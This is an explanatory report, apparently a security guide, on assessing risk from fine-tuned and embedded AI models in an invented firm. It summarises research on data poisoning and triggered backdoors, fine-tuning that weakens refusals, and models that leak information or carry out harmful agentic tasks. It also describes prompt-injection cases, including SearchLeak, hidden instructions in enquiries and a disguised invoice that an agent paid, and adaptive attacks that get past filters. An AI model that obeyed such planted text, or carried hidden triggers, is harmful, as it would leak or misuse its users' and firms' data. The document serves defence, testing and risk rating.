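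The bad behaviour may appear only in certain contexts. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a mixture of ordinary answers and answers that cheated on how a task was scored. The cheating answers came with a particular instruction. When that instruction accompanied unrelated questions, 15.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% under a normal instruction and 4.3% for the untrained model. A tester who used only the normal instruction would have missed the problem. The invented firm should therefore ask its test questions both plainly and in the ticket format that the model saw during training.

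Training on harmless examples of tool use can have a similar effect. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes tests of whether Llama 3.3 70B would leak information to serve a goal. The leak rate rose from 4.6% to 15.5% after training on harmless examples of tool use, and to about 24% after training on harmful ones. Filtering the harmful set made no meaningful difference. However, the models showed no scheming in a separate set of tests, so the damage was limited.

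### Whether fine-tuning makes prompt injection easier

Evidence on how fine-tuning affects a model's safeguards is limited. *CyberLLMInstruct* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025) tested seven open models before and after training on cybersecurity material, and all seven became less resistant to attack. Llama 3.1 8B's score for resisting prompt injection fell from 0.95 to 0.15. But the training data deliberately included malware and phishing, so these results are weak evidence about models trained on routine business material, such as replies to questions about printers.

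*Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a contrasting result. It describes models that learned a single task, summarising, without first learning to follow general instructions. Planted instructions sometimes worked on these models, but much less often than on ordinary chat models. Most firms start from a chat model, so this result may not apply to them either.

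The studies of refusals don't answer the question. Many planted instructions look harmless, such as one to add a reference number to a link, so a model that refuses every harmful request might still follow them. Until someone tests chat models trained on ordinary business records, a firm has to measure the effect on its own model.

### When a weak refusal matters

If an employee asks an internal summariser how to rob a bank and it answers, that is embarrassing, but the employee could have found similar advice elsewhere and the summariser can only produce text. The firm has more reason to worry about whether the tool's summaries are accurate.

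Suppose the firm lets the help-desk model reset passwords. Someone writes that the finance director is locked out and asks for the reset link to go to a personal address. If the model sends it, that person can take over the director's account. The request isn't obviously harmful like the prompts in a typical list of harmful prompts, so the firm has to write its own test requests, based on what the model can do and what a technician should refuse.

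Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, studied models that act on websites and run code. After training on harmless web tasks, Llama 3.1 8B carried out 62% of harmful web tasks, up from 24%, and its refusal rate fell from 32% to 8%. Commercial models showed similar damage. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, carried out 78% of harmful coding tasks after training on harmless ones, up from 50%.

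Some of this rise came from greater skill. Before training, Llama completed only 2% of the harmless web tasks, so it would have failed at many harmful ones even if it had tried. Qwen 2.5 7B refused slightly more harmful web tasks after training, yet carried out four times as many as before. A firm that counts only refusals could therefore miss a model that has become more dangerous because it is better at completing tasks.

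### What outsiders can hide

A firm rarely builds a model entirely from its own materials. Each item it takes from elsewhere can carry something unwanted.

| Item from outside | What an attacker could hide in it | Useful check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Behaviour that appears only after a trigger, such as a certain phrase | Confirm the publisher and the file's hash; test the model's behaviour | A trigger that no test contains |
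| Adapter | The same, in a much smaller file | Compare the base model's answers with and without the adapter | A trigger that no test contains |
| Dataset | Examples that teach such behaviour | Find out who could add to it; test a model trained on the final mixture | Examples that look ordinary |
| Model file | Code that runs when a program loads it | Use a format that holds only data; open it on an isolated machine | Flaws in the loading software |

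LoRA adapters are small, but poisoned training data can still reliably plant hidden behaviour in them, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026). Public sites host hundreds of thousands of user-uploaded adapters, and people often deploy them after only a quick check.

The risk from model files is more like an ordinary software risk. PyTorch, a common toolkit for building models, has long saved them in Python's pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding a saved object, and loading the file runs them, including any commands an attacker has added. Those commands run before anyone asks the model a question, so testing its answers would not catch them.

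*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) shows how complex these origins can be. Its dataset, LLMSCBench, covers 3,859 applications on Hugging Face and 109,211 related models. About 43% of the models that the applications used directly were fine-tuned from other models, and one family was 40 generations deep. About 90% of all the models descended from 161 originals, so a flaw in one original could affect many others.

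The origins of the training data were much harder to trace. The researchers could link only 68 of the 2,406 datasets behind these applications to another dataset, largely because nobody had documented the connections. They also found that 49% of the applications relied on software libraries with known vulnerabilities. An available update could have reduced the risk in about 70% of those vulnerable applications. Many of the applications studied are little-used public demonstrations, so company software may well do better.

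### How little poisoned data is enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a large amount of good data prevents a few bad documents from affecting a model. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included a fixed number of documents meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

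The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked on every size of model with 250. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text. When the researchers fine-tuned models to answer harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

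Making a model produce gibberish is a fairly harmless goal, and the researchers could write the poisoned documents however they liked. An outsider who emails the invented firm's help desk has less control, because a technician writes the reply that the model learns from. Someone who can edit closed tickets, or a contractor who prepares the training data, can change both the email and the reply. The firm should therefore record who could change the data as well as where it came from.

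Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen an attack. They made 5,000 training examples that looked unrelated to German but were meant to make a model answer in German whenever a certain name appeared. A model trained only on these examples never did so. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same task, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared and never otherwise.

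Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone leave the cause unclear, because the task and the name always appear together. Training then tends to link the unwanted behaviour to the task. Clean examples show the same task without the name, so training links the behaviour to the name instead. This fits their finding that replacing the clean examples with general instructions produced no German at all.

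The experiments with language models used two small models and poisoned data that the researchers had made themselves, so nobody knows how often this happens outside a laboratory. The effect does undermine the common practice of checking a dataset by training a trial model on it alone. The invented firm could buy a set of sample tickets, test them this way and find nothing wrong, yet the hidden behaviour could appear for the first time when the firm mixes them with thousands of its own tickets. The firm has to test the model it intends to run, trained on all the data together.

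Souly and colleagues found that later training on clean data slowly weakened the planted behaviour. But a firm shouldn't rely on its own training to remove such behaviour from a downloaded model, because *All-in-One* (2026) shows that harmless fine-tuning can also activate it, depending on the data.

### Recording origins and opening files safely

The inventory already holds a hash for the help-desk model's base and adapter. Before the firm trains the next version, it adds four things to the record:

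- who published the base model, where the firm downloaded it, and whether its hash matches the one the publisher gives
- every earlier model that the base descends from, as far back as anyone has documented
- the source of each part of the training data, and who could add to it or edit it
- the training settings, the random seed and a hash of the final dataset

A matching hash proves that the file is the one the publisher released, but not that it was safe. The record is still very useful if someone later discovers a problem, because the firm can look up within minutes whether it used the affected model or dataset.

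The firm accepts model files only in formats that store numbers and labels without any commands, such as safetensors. It also turns off any option that lets a loading program download and run code supplied with a model. If a model exists only as a pickle file, somebody converts it on a machine with no network connection and no stored passwords. A clean scan on the download site isn't enough, because Ma and colleagues mention malicious models that got past such scans. The loading software also needs updates, since they cite a flaw in the Keras toolkit that let attackers inject code.

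A safe file format protects the computer that loads the model but not against behaviour hidden in the model's weights, which testers can find only by examining its answers.

### Comparing the model before and after training

Testers look for hidden damage by comparing a model with one they trust, according to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026). For an internal model, the obvious choice is the base model. Both need the same system prompt, settings and tools, or any difference in their results may not come from fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues' models had different safety scores even before fine-tuning because their system prompts differed.

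The firm prepares 400 requests for each of four tests. The first uses general harmful requests from public collections. The second uses requests that a technician should refuse, such as a request to send someone else's reset link. The third uses tickets that contain planted instructions. The last uses ordinary tickets, because a model that refuses everything would do very well on the other three.

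Before running any tests, the service manager and the security team agree in writing how much worse the new model may be. They choose a margin of 5 percentage points for each of the first three tests. They set the margin in advance because people who have spent weeks on a model will otherwise find reasons to accept any result.

Each request goes to both models, so the comparison depends on the requests that they treat differently. Let b be the number that only the new model answers, c the number that only the base model answers, and n the total. Then:

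rise = (b − c) / n

highest plausible rise = rise + 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The second line gives the highest plausible rise, an approximate 95% upper limit. Subtracting the last term instead of adding it gives the lowest plausible rise. The model passes if the highest plausible rise is below the margin and fails if the lowest is above it. Otherwise the result is unclear, and the firm needs to test more requests.

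| Test, 400 requests each (invented results) | Base model | New adapter | Rise | Highest plausible rise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests answered | 8 (2.0%) | 52 (13.0%) | 11.0 points | 13.7 points | Fail |
| Help-desk misuse requests answered | 20 (5.0%) | 30 (7.5%) | 2.5 points | 4.4 points | Pass |
| Planted instructions followed | 72 (18.0%) | 84 (21.0%) | 3.0 points | 5.8 points | Unclear |
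| Ordinary tickets with a usable draft | 232 (58.0%) | 336 (84.0%) | 26.0 points | Not needed | Better |

In the first row, the new adapter answered 46 requests that the base model did not, and the base model answered two that the adapter did not. The lowest plausible rise in the share of requests answered is 8.3 points, so the failure isn't due to chance. A team that looked only at the last row, where the model did very well, would have missed it.

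The second row passes because a technician reads every draft before sending it, which allows a wider margin. If the model could reset passwords itself, the firm would want a margin of perhaps 1 point, and the same result would not pass. Testing against a margin that small takes many more requests, because 22 disagreements among 400 requests would leave a highest plausible rise of 1.9 points even if the two models had answered the same number.

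The firm trains the adapter further on 50 requests with correct refusals, a number based on Guo and colleagues' result. None of them comes from the test, because a model trained on the test questions would pass without being any safer. The second version answers 14 of the general harmful requests, and the highest plausible rise is 3.0 points. The firm also runs 1,600 planted instructions, of which the base model follows 18% and the second version 20%. The highest plausible rise is now 3.4 points, so the second version passes this test too. The firm repeats the other two tests, since the extra training could have changed their results.

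A second model usually judges whether each answer counts as a refusal. Two such judges agreed on 98.7% of the answers from the models Cao and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, but on only 93.3% of those from the models they fine-tuned by changing all the weights. A person should read a sample of the answers, especially those that begin with a warning and then help anyway.

Averages can also hide a weakness in one kind of request. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) examines a model trained to recognise malicious computer commands. The training improved its results on familiar commands but made it easier to fool with rewritten ones, which standard tests did not include. The paper recommends finding the types of input on which the base and fine-tuned models differ most, then testing variations of them. For the help desk, that could mean rewording the 46 requests that only the new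 adapter answered.

The firm repeats the whole comparison for every new version, always against the original base model. If it compared each version only with the previous one, four versions in a row could each get 4 points worse and still pass, leaving the model 16 points worse than the original. The firm also needs a fixed upper limit on the share of harmful requests a model answers, because some base models start out badly. One base model tested by Cao and colleagues answered 24% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning.

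### What no test can exclude

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model won't reveal a flaw that both share. If someone planted a trigger in the base model, for example, the fine-tuned version may respond to it in the same way.

Testers are very unlikely to find a trigger by searching for it directly. If the trigger is a pair of words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 2.5 billion possible ordered pairs, and a firm that tried a million of them would cover 0.04%. A real trigger could also be longer, or be a date or a style of writing. An input that only resembles the trigger sometimes exposes the planted behaviour. In Clarke and colleagues' model, an instruction similar to the trigger brought out some of the misaligned answers, but Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned models mostly ignored phrases close to the real one.

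The firm can improve its chances of finding planted behaviour by testing features that distinguish one source of training data from the rest, such as a contractor's standard footer or the name of one office. Testing the office name would have exposed the German answers, because the name appeared in every poisoned example and in none of the clean ones. This method works only for data the firm can inspect, which rules out the base model's data, still listed in the help-desk record as "training data not published".

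## Combining the results into a rating for the whole organisation

So far the invented firm has mostly examined its models one at a time. Its managers also need to know the firm's overall risk, which can be unacceptable even when each of a dozen models looks acceptable on its own.

### How small risks add up

Suppose each of the 12 models has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws are independent because each comes from a mistake in that model's own training data. The chance that none of the 12 has a serious flaw is 0.95¹², or about 54%, so the chance that at least one does is about 46%.

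If the flaw is instead in the base model that all 12 models share, the chance of having any flawed model is only 5%, but all 12 would then fail together.

| | Separate flaws | One flaw in the shared base |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one model is flawed | 46% | 5% |
| Chance that all 12 are flawed | About 2 in 10 quadrillion | 5% |
| Average number of flawed models | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The averages are the same, but the consequences differ. The firm can switch off a flawed adapter and let staff use the base model, as it did for 44 of its technicians, but if the flaw is in the base model, switching off the adapter doesn't remove it.

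Most firms face both the risk of a flaw in a shared base model and the risk of separate flaws in the adapters. If 12 models share a base that has a 2% chance of a flaw, and each model's adapter has a separate 3% chance, then each model has about a 5% chance of being flawed. The chance that at least one model is flawed is 32%, and the chance that all 12 are flawed is 2%.

The 5% is an assumption, so the firm shouldn't report "46%" as a measurement. The calculation is still a good reason to record shared parts separately. Embedded assistants also share parts. If 20 of the firm's 38 applications with assistants use the same model supplier, one flaw in that supplier's model could affect all 20, even though they look unrelated in the inventory.

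### What testing a sample can miss

Suppose the firm has time to test only four of its 12 adapters, chosen at random. If exactly one adapter is flawed, the firm has a 67% chance (8/12) of missing it, even with a perfect test. If two are flawed, the chance of missing both is 42%, and if three are flawed, the chance of missing all of them is 25%. If only one is flawed, the firm would have to test 11 of the 12 to have at least a 90% chance of including it.

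Testing a sample of adapters works better for finding a flaw in the shared base model, because every adapter has it. Suppose each test has an independent 50% chance of detecting such a flaw. Four clean tests would then reduce the probability that the flaw exists from 5% to about 0.3%. But if the flaw appears only after a trigger phrase that none of the tests contains, the probability stays at 5% however many adapters pass. The firm should therefore use varied tests for the base model, and run at least a short test on every adapter for flaws of its own.

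Testing the most exposed models first is sensible, but they are not a random sample, so finding no problems in them is weak evidence about the security of the rest.

### Risks that appear only in combination

Natanzi and Tang point out that many real attacks combine several techniques. In their example, an attacker hides an instruction in a document that an assistant retrieves, and the instruction makes the model reveal its prompt and use a tool that has too many permissions. They also argue that defences against single attacks rarely work well together, which they list as an open problem.

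A connector might let the invented firm's CRM assistant ask the help-desk model about known faults. The connector signs in with a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The help-desk model's access check accepts that account whoever is asking, so a salesperson could get answers drawn from restricted tickets. An outsider could do the same through a planted instruction. The connected system has both access to the old tickets, which the CRM assistant lacks on its own, and a route to the public web, which the help-desk model lacks. The access rule for fine-tuned models therefore has to apply to the whole chain, so that everyone who will see the answer is entitled to use every model that contributed to it.

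A router is a program that selects which model answers a question. If it chooses by topic before checking permissions, it may send a question to a model that the user isn't allowed to use. The AdapterSwap system, which chose adapters by the wording of the question, often picked the wrong one. Those mistakes only made the answers worse, but in a router without a permission check they could also disclose restricted data. The router should first remove every model that the user may not use. Its error messages also need care, since "You do not have access to the redundancy planning model" reveals that somebody is planning redundancies.

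Answers that are harmless separately can also reveal a restricted fact when combined. Suppose the intranet search gives the average salary of a five-person team as £52,000, and a budgeting assistant gives the average for the team's four engineers as £48,000. The fifth member, the manager, must earn 5 × £52,000 − 4 × £48,000, which is £68,000. Neither answer contains anyone's salary, so a filter that checks them separately would pass both. The access rule would also pass them if all staff may read both summaries.

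Finally, one server may run all 12 adapters. To save memory, it keeps a single copy of the base model and uses a label on each request to choose which adapter to add. If a programming mistake swaps two labels, a user gets answers from somebody else's adapter, even though sign-in worked correctly. A fault or break-in on that server also affects all 12 models.

The table gives the basis for each risk. "Argument" means the risk follows from how the parts work, but no measurement supports it.

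| Combination | Basis | Test for the invented firm |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant calls an internal model | Argument, though AppOmni has described related attacks in which one agent recruits another | Train a copy of the help-desk model on canaries, then ask for them through the CRM from a sales account |
| Router chooses the model | Measured for wrong choices; argument for leaks | Send 300 varied questions from an account that may use only one model, and log which model answers |
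| Several answers reveal a fact | The subtraction is certain; argument for how often assistants would supply the figures | Give a tester an ordinary account, every assistant it can use and ten restricted facts to work out |
| Adapters share a server | Argument, though Check Point demonstrated a related leak between ChatGPT accounts | Train each test adapter to give its own code word, send 3,000 mixed requests at once and look for wrong code words |

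If all 3,000 mixed requests return the right code word, the "three divided by n" bound puts the rate of wrong code words below about 0.1%. A busy server may behave differently from a quiet one, so the test should run at the heaviest normal load.

### The dispute over SearchLeak's score

Most security teams rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each one from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the score depends on eight values. Four describe how hard the attack is: where the attacker can be, how complex the attack is, what account it needs, and whether another person must take part. The fifth, scope, is whether the damage crosses into a separate system. The last three are the effects on confidentiality, integrity (whether data stays correct) and availability. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or higher are critical.

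SearchLeak, the one-click flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how much a single value can matter. News reports gave it conflicting scores, but the official records resolve most of the differences.

Microsoft's record of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), gives a score of 6.5 and lists user interaction as "Required". It also lists the severity as "Critical", but that label comes from Microsoft's separate severity system.

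The other score came from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. According to the change log in CVEFeed's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), NVD added its own analysis on 8 June. It agreed with Microsoft on seven values but set user interaction to "None", which raises the score to 7.5.

Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) and The Hacker News therefore reported both scores correctly. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* said both official records showed 6.5, but NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 06/18/2026* (2026) still listed the disagreement three days after the attack became public. The Next Web may have read Microsoft's values, which NVD's record also contains. TechRadar's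 *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reported that Microsoft had rated the flaw "10/10 critical", but Microsoft's record has no such score.

The arithmetic is simple for a flaw like this one, where the scope is unchanged. CVSS adds an impact part to an exploitability part and rounds the total up to one decimal place. SearchLeak's impact part is 3.60 in both versions. The exploitability part includes a multiplier of 0.85 if nobody else has to act and 0.62 if somebody does:

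- No user action: 3.60 + 3.89 = 7.49 before rounding more precisely to 7.48, which becomes 7.5
- User action required: 3.60 + 2.84 = 6.43 from the unrounded parts, which becomes 6.5

The parts above are rounded to two decimal places, and the exact totals are 7.482 and 6.430.

Microsoft's value fits the attack better, because Taler describes a victim who has to click a link. NVD said it chose "None" because "User Interaction not identified". Microsoft's one-sentence public description didn't mention a link, and Varonis didn't publish the details until 15 June, so NVD's analysts probably couldn't confirm that a click was necessary.

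Such disagreements are common. NVD's June comparison covers eight values for each of 40 Microsoft flaws, and the two organisations agreed on 253 of the 320 (79%). They disagreed about user interaction for eight flaws and about scope for 23. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/10/2026* (2026) lists the same disagreement over user interaction for another flaw. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-42895* describes that flaw as letting an attacker tamper with data through Microsoft Copilot.

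Customers will also more often have only the vendor's score, without a second opinion such as NVD's. Reports of new flaws rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST (2026) announced in April that NVD would no longer routinely score flaws that the submitting organisation had already scored. Vendors have an interest in low scores, although in this case the vendor's lower score was better supported.

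The invented firm faces the same question about its CRM. A planted web enquiry takes effect only when a salesperson asks the assistant about it. If that counts as user interaction, a leak like SearchLeak's would score 6.5, and if not, 7.5. EchoLeak also depended on somebody using Copilot normally, yet The Next Web describes it as requiring no user interaction and gives its score as 9.3. (Other values may account for part of that difference.)

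Salespeople ask about new enquiries every day, so requiring that action offers almost no protection. Even requiring a click may offer little protection in a large firm. If 3% of staff would click a convincing link and an attacker sends it to 100 of them, the chance of at least one click is about 95%. The firm should therefore record the exact action that a score assumes, such as "opens a new enquiry", and how often staff do it.

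### What the scoring schemes leave out

CVSS describes a technical flaw, and two flaws with the same score can need very different responses. Suppose any technician can use an ordinary account to make the help-desk model reveal passwords over the firm's network, without anyone else having to act. The CVSS 3.1 multiplier for needing an ordinary account is also 0.62, so the flaw scores 6.5, the same as Microsoft's score for SearchLeak. Microsoft could repair SearchLeak centrally, but the firm would have to change passwords and train a new adapter.

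The base score also leaves out how often a model follows a planted instruction, how valuable a particular customer's data is, and whether other models share the flaw.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has a scheme for AI agents called AIVSS. Version 0.8 (2026) starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and adds an amount for what the agent can do:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

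AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum is the total of the scores for ten characteristics, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They are autonomy, tools, use of natural language, awareness of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory between sessions, changing identity, work with other agents, and self-modification. The threat multiplier is 1 for a flaw that attackers are already using, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection.

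Suppose the CRM finding has a CVSS 4.0 score of 6.0, a factor sum of 5 and a demonstrated exploit. The uplift is 4 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.94, which gives 7.94 before mitigation. The final score depends heavily on how the assessor judges the protection:

| Protection | AIVSS score | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or none | 7.9 | High |
| Partial | 6.6 | Medium |
| Strong | 5.3 | Medium |

"Partial" seems right for the CRM, whose block on outgoing requests has so far held only against fixed wordings. The formula also caps the score at 6.7 when protection is strong, which is questionable because no finding can then be rated high, however bad the result would be if the protection failed. OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional.

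AIVSS addresses an important gap in CVSS by separating damage caused by the flaw from damage made possible by the agent's powers. If a small CVSS score becomes a large AIVSS score, OWASP advises limiting the agent as well as repairing the flaw. CVSS 4.0 also helps, since it replaces the scope metric with separate impact ratings for the flawed system and the systems beyond it.

The scheme suits fine-tuned models less well. Its memory factor measures what an agent retains between sessions, so an assessor would give the help-desk adapter 0, even though the adapter's weights contain passwords from old tickets. None of the ten factors covers the sensitivity of training data or whether a leak can be undone. OWASP also warns users not to average AIVSS scores, because the gap between 5 and 6 may not mean the same as the gap between 9 and 10. The warning is sound, but the formula has the same problem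 because it adds and multiplies such scores.

NIST's AI documents do a different job. They help an assessor to name attacks and choose controls, and do not replace a severity score:

- Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of a model's life at which they occur. This draft appeared on 9 November, and NIST (2026) is accepting comments until 18 December.
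- Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, set priorities for securing AI systems, using AI in defence and resisting attacks that use AI. It is a preliminary draft.
- NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) plans sets of security controls for particular uses, including adapting generative AI and running several agents together. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027.

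NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* is the same overlay project under a new name. NIST changed the name in October 2026, after an executive order required US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a few questions to reach a decision, without a numerical score. Exploit Intel's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* gives the answers that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded for SearchLeak: no known exploitation, not automatable, and partial technical impact. These answers are easier to check than a score of 6.5 because a reader can disagree with one without having to analyse the whole score. OWASP is working on an SSVC method for AI agents to use alongside AIVSS.

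### Rating three findings

The invented firm keeps CVSS scores for comparison with its other software, but ranks its AI findings by what data someone could reach, where the attacker starts, how good the evidence is, and whether the firm could undo the harm.

The initial rating is High if exposing the data could seriously hurt a person or a client and the firm couldn't undo the harm, Medium if only one of these is true, and Low if neither is. The firm lowers the rating by one level if an attacker would need access that few people have, such as an administrator's account. It lowers the rating to Low if everyone who could exploit the problem is already entitled to the data.

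The firm records evidence separately and does not let it change the rating. Otherwise, a severe but untested problem could look the same as a moderate, confirmed one.

| | CRM assistant obeys web enquiries | Intranet search quotes a salary file | Help-desk adapter repeats secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data reachable | Every client record the user can open | Salaries of 400 staff | Passwords and health details in old tickets |
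| Attacker's starting point | Anyone who can fill in the web form | Any of 3,000 employees | Six technicians who can already read the tickets |
| Evidence | Followed 21 of 60 planted instructions; no leak in 60 trials | Quoted the file in 10 of 10 tests from an ordinary account | Reproduced 4 of 50 codes that a test copy had seen once |
| Can the firm undo it? | It can restore changed records but not recall stolen ones | It can close the file but not make people forget it | It can change passwords but not health details |
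| Rating (invented) | High, partly confirmed | High, confirmed | Low, confirmed in a test copy |

CVSS is of little use for the salary file because there is no software flaw to score. The search program correctly showed employees a file that they had permission to open.

The CRM rating covers damage to records as well as data theft. The assistant can change contact details and deal stages without confirmation, so a planted instruction might do damage even if no data can leave the system. The firm has not tested this yet and should do so next.

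The help-desk adapter would have been rated High before the firm restricted it. Its Low rating covers only what can happen from now on. Replies that technicians have already sent may contain secrets, and the firm needs to search them separately.

### From single findings to the whole firm

*Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft, recommends using registers of technology risks as input to a risk profile for the whole enterprise. It is hard to summarise the registers without hiding the worst entries. For example, if 47 models score 2 and three score 9, the average of 2.4 looks reassuring but doesn't reveal the three high-risk models.

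The invented firm therefore uses its highest open rating as the overall rating, and reports it with the facts needed to interpret it:

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Overall rating | High, because of the CRM assistant and the intranet search |
| Tested so far | 4 of 12 adapters; 6 of 38 embedded assistants |
| Shared parts | One base model for 12 adapters; one model supplier for 20 applications |
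| Unknown | How long the CRM's newest model supplier keeps prompts; how well the CRM vendor separates tenants |

A large firm will nearly always have at least one High finding, so its managers may stop paying attention to the rating. Listing the findings responsible helps, because managers can see which two problems they would have to fix to lower the rating. The untested models also need to stay visible, or the firm could look more secure by testing less.

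Using the highest rating can also miss a serious route formed by several lesser findings. The firm therefore also rates each route from an attacker's starting point to the data. If someone connected the current help-desk adapter to the CRM through a service account, a stranger using a web form might be able to reach the passwords in old tickets. The adapter's rating would rise from Low to High, even though neither model had changed.

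## Reducing the exposure and knowing when to assess again

The invented firm can restrict access to its salary file in minutes, but it can't stop the CRM's assistant from following planted instructions, because only the vendor can change how the assistant works. The firm can still limit the effects of those instructions.

### What a customer can do about an embedded assistant

| Measure | When it fits | Cost | What it leaves open |
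|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the feature off | A confirmed leak has no fix, or the feature isn't worth the risk | Staff lose the feature, and some may paste the same data into a public chatbot | Prompts already in the vendor's logs; an update that turns the feature on again |
| Remove a connector | The assistant can reach data, or send it out, through another application | Staff copy things across by hand | Any copy the other service has already made |
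| Correct permissions | The assistant quotes documents that somebody shared too widely | Document owners' time; some people lose access they need | What people have already read; files the check missed |
| Restrict ways out | A canary got out, or only one control stops it | Some genuine images and links stop working | Permitted sites that pass data on, as Bing did in SearchLeak |
| Require approval for actions | The assistant can change records or send messages | A few seconds for every action | Approvals that people give without reading |

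For the intranet search, the firm removes company-wide access to the salary file and looks for similar mistakes. Suppose 600 of the files open to all staff contain words such as "salary" or "password". At two minutes each, their owners need 20 hours in total to check them. Meanwhile, the firm can quickly exclude the riskiest folders from the assistant's search, but anyone with a link can still open the files, and another assistant may find them.

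For the CRM, the firm disconnects the company document store and switches the assistant off for web enquiries, where it followed planted instructions most often. Salespeople now read these enquiries themselves, about 500 a week, which takes about eight hours at a minute each. The firm leaves the assistant on for email because the sales team relies on it there. The finding therefore stays High, although a successful attack would reach less data.

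The CRM's assistant also makes about 2,000 changes to records a week. Approving each one would take more than eight hours at 15 seconds a change, and people would soon stop reading them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) suggests matching the approval to the risk. Reading ordinary data would need no approval, a change in the user's own workspace would need a quick confirmation if it used untrusted data, and irreversible or external actions would need stronger approval. If outside text influenced 300 of the 2,000 changes, confirming only those would take 75 minutes a week. But the CRM would have to track which changes those were, and only the vendor can build that tracking.

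Other repairs are also up to the vendor. Taler advises sanitizing an assistant's answer as the browser displays it, which would have closed the timing gap in SearchLeak. Customers cannot do this, nor can they separate the vendor's search indexes or delete prompts from a model supplier's logs.

### How CaMeL limits planted text

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind (2025), restricts what can happen if a model obeys a planted instruction, whereas many defences try to stop the model from obeying it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's two parts: a pair of models protects the choice of actions, and labels control where data may go.

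Suppose a salesperson asks an assistant built this way to summarise a new enquiry and send the summary to the sales manager. The enquiry contains a hidden instruction to email the client list to a stranger.

1. A planning model receives the salesperson's request and a description of the available tools, but not the enquiry. It writes a short program that fetches the enquiry, summarises it and sends the summary to the manager.
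2. An interpreter runs the program. It gives the enquiry to a second, quarantined model, which writes the summary and has no tools.
3. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it. The summary inherits the enquiry's label.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against the firm's policies, such as a rule that client data may go only to people allowed to read it.

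The quarantined model may obey the hidden instruction, but it can only produce text. The program has no step that fetches the client list, and nothing in the enquiry can add one. The enquiry can still make the summary false. It can also affect a choice that the program already contains. For instance, if the program alerts a director to urgent enquiries, the enquiry can claim to be urgent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this influence on a choice branch steering.

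### How filters and CaMeL perform against adaptive attackers

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters for planted instructions and six other defences against an adaptive attacker. The attacker could revise its text up to six times, knowing only how often each version had worked. The table shows some of the results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini. Progent limits which tools an agent may use, and ROPE, like CaMeL, restricts where the information used in an action may come from.

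| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The PIGuard filter appeared to work perfectly until the attacker adapted. In one test, it removed a crude instruction from a bill but passed a version that read like an ordinary invoice with the attacker's account number, and the agent paid it. Such a bill contains little that a filter looking for instructions could detect.

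Adaptive attacks beat PIGuard more often when requests were vague. They succeeded in 54% of cases when users left the choice of action to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, and in 17% when users specified the action and its details. The 54% figure comes from only 24 cases, but telling staff to name the action and the recipient takes almost no effort.

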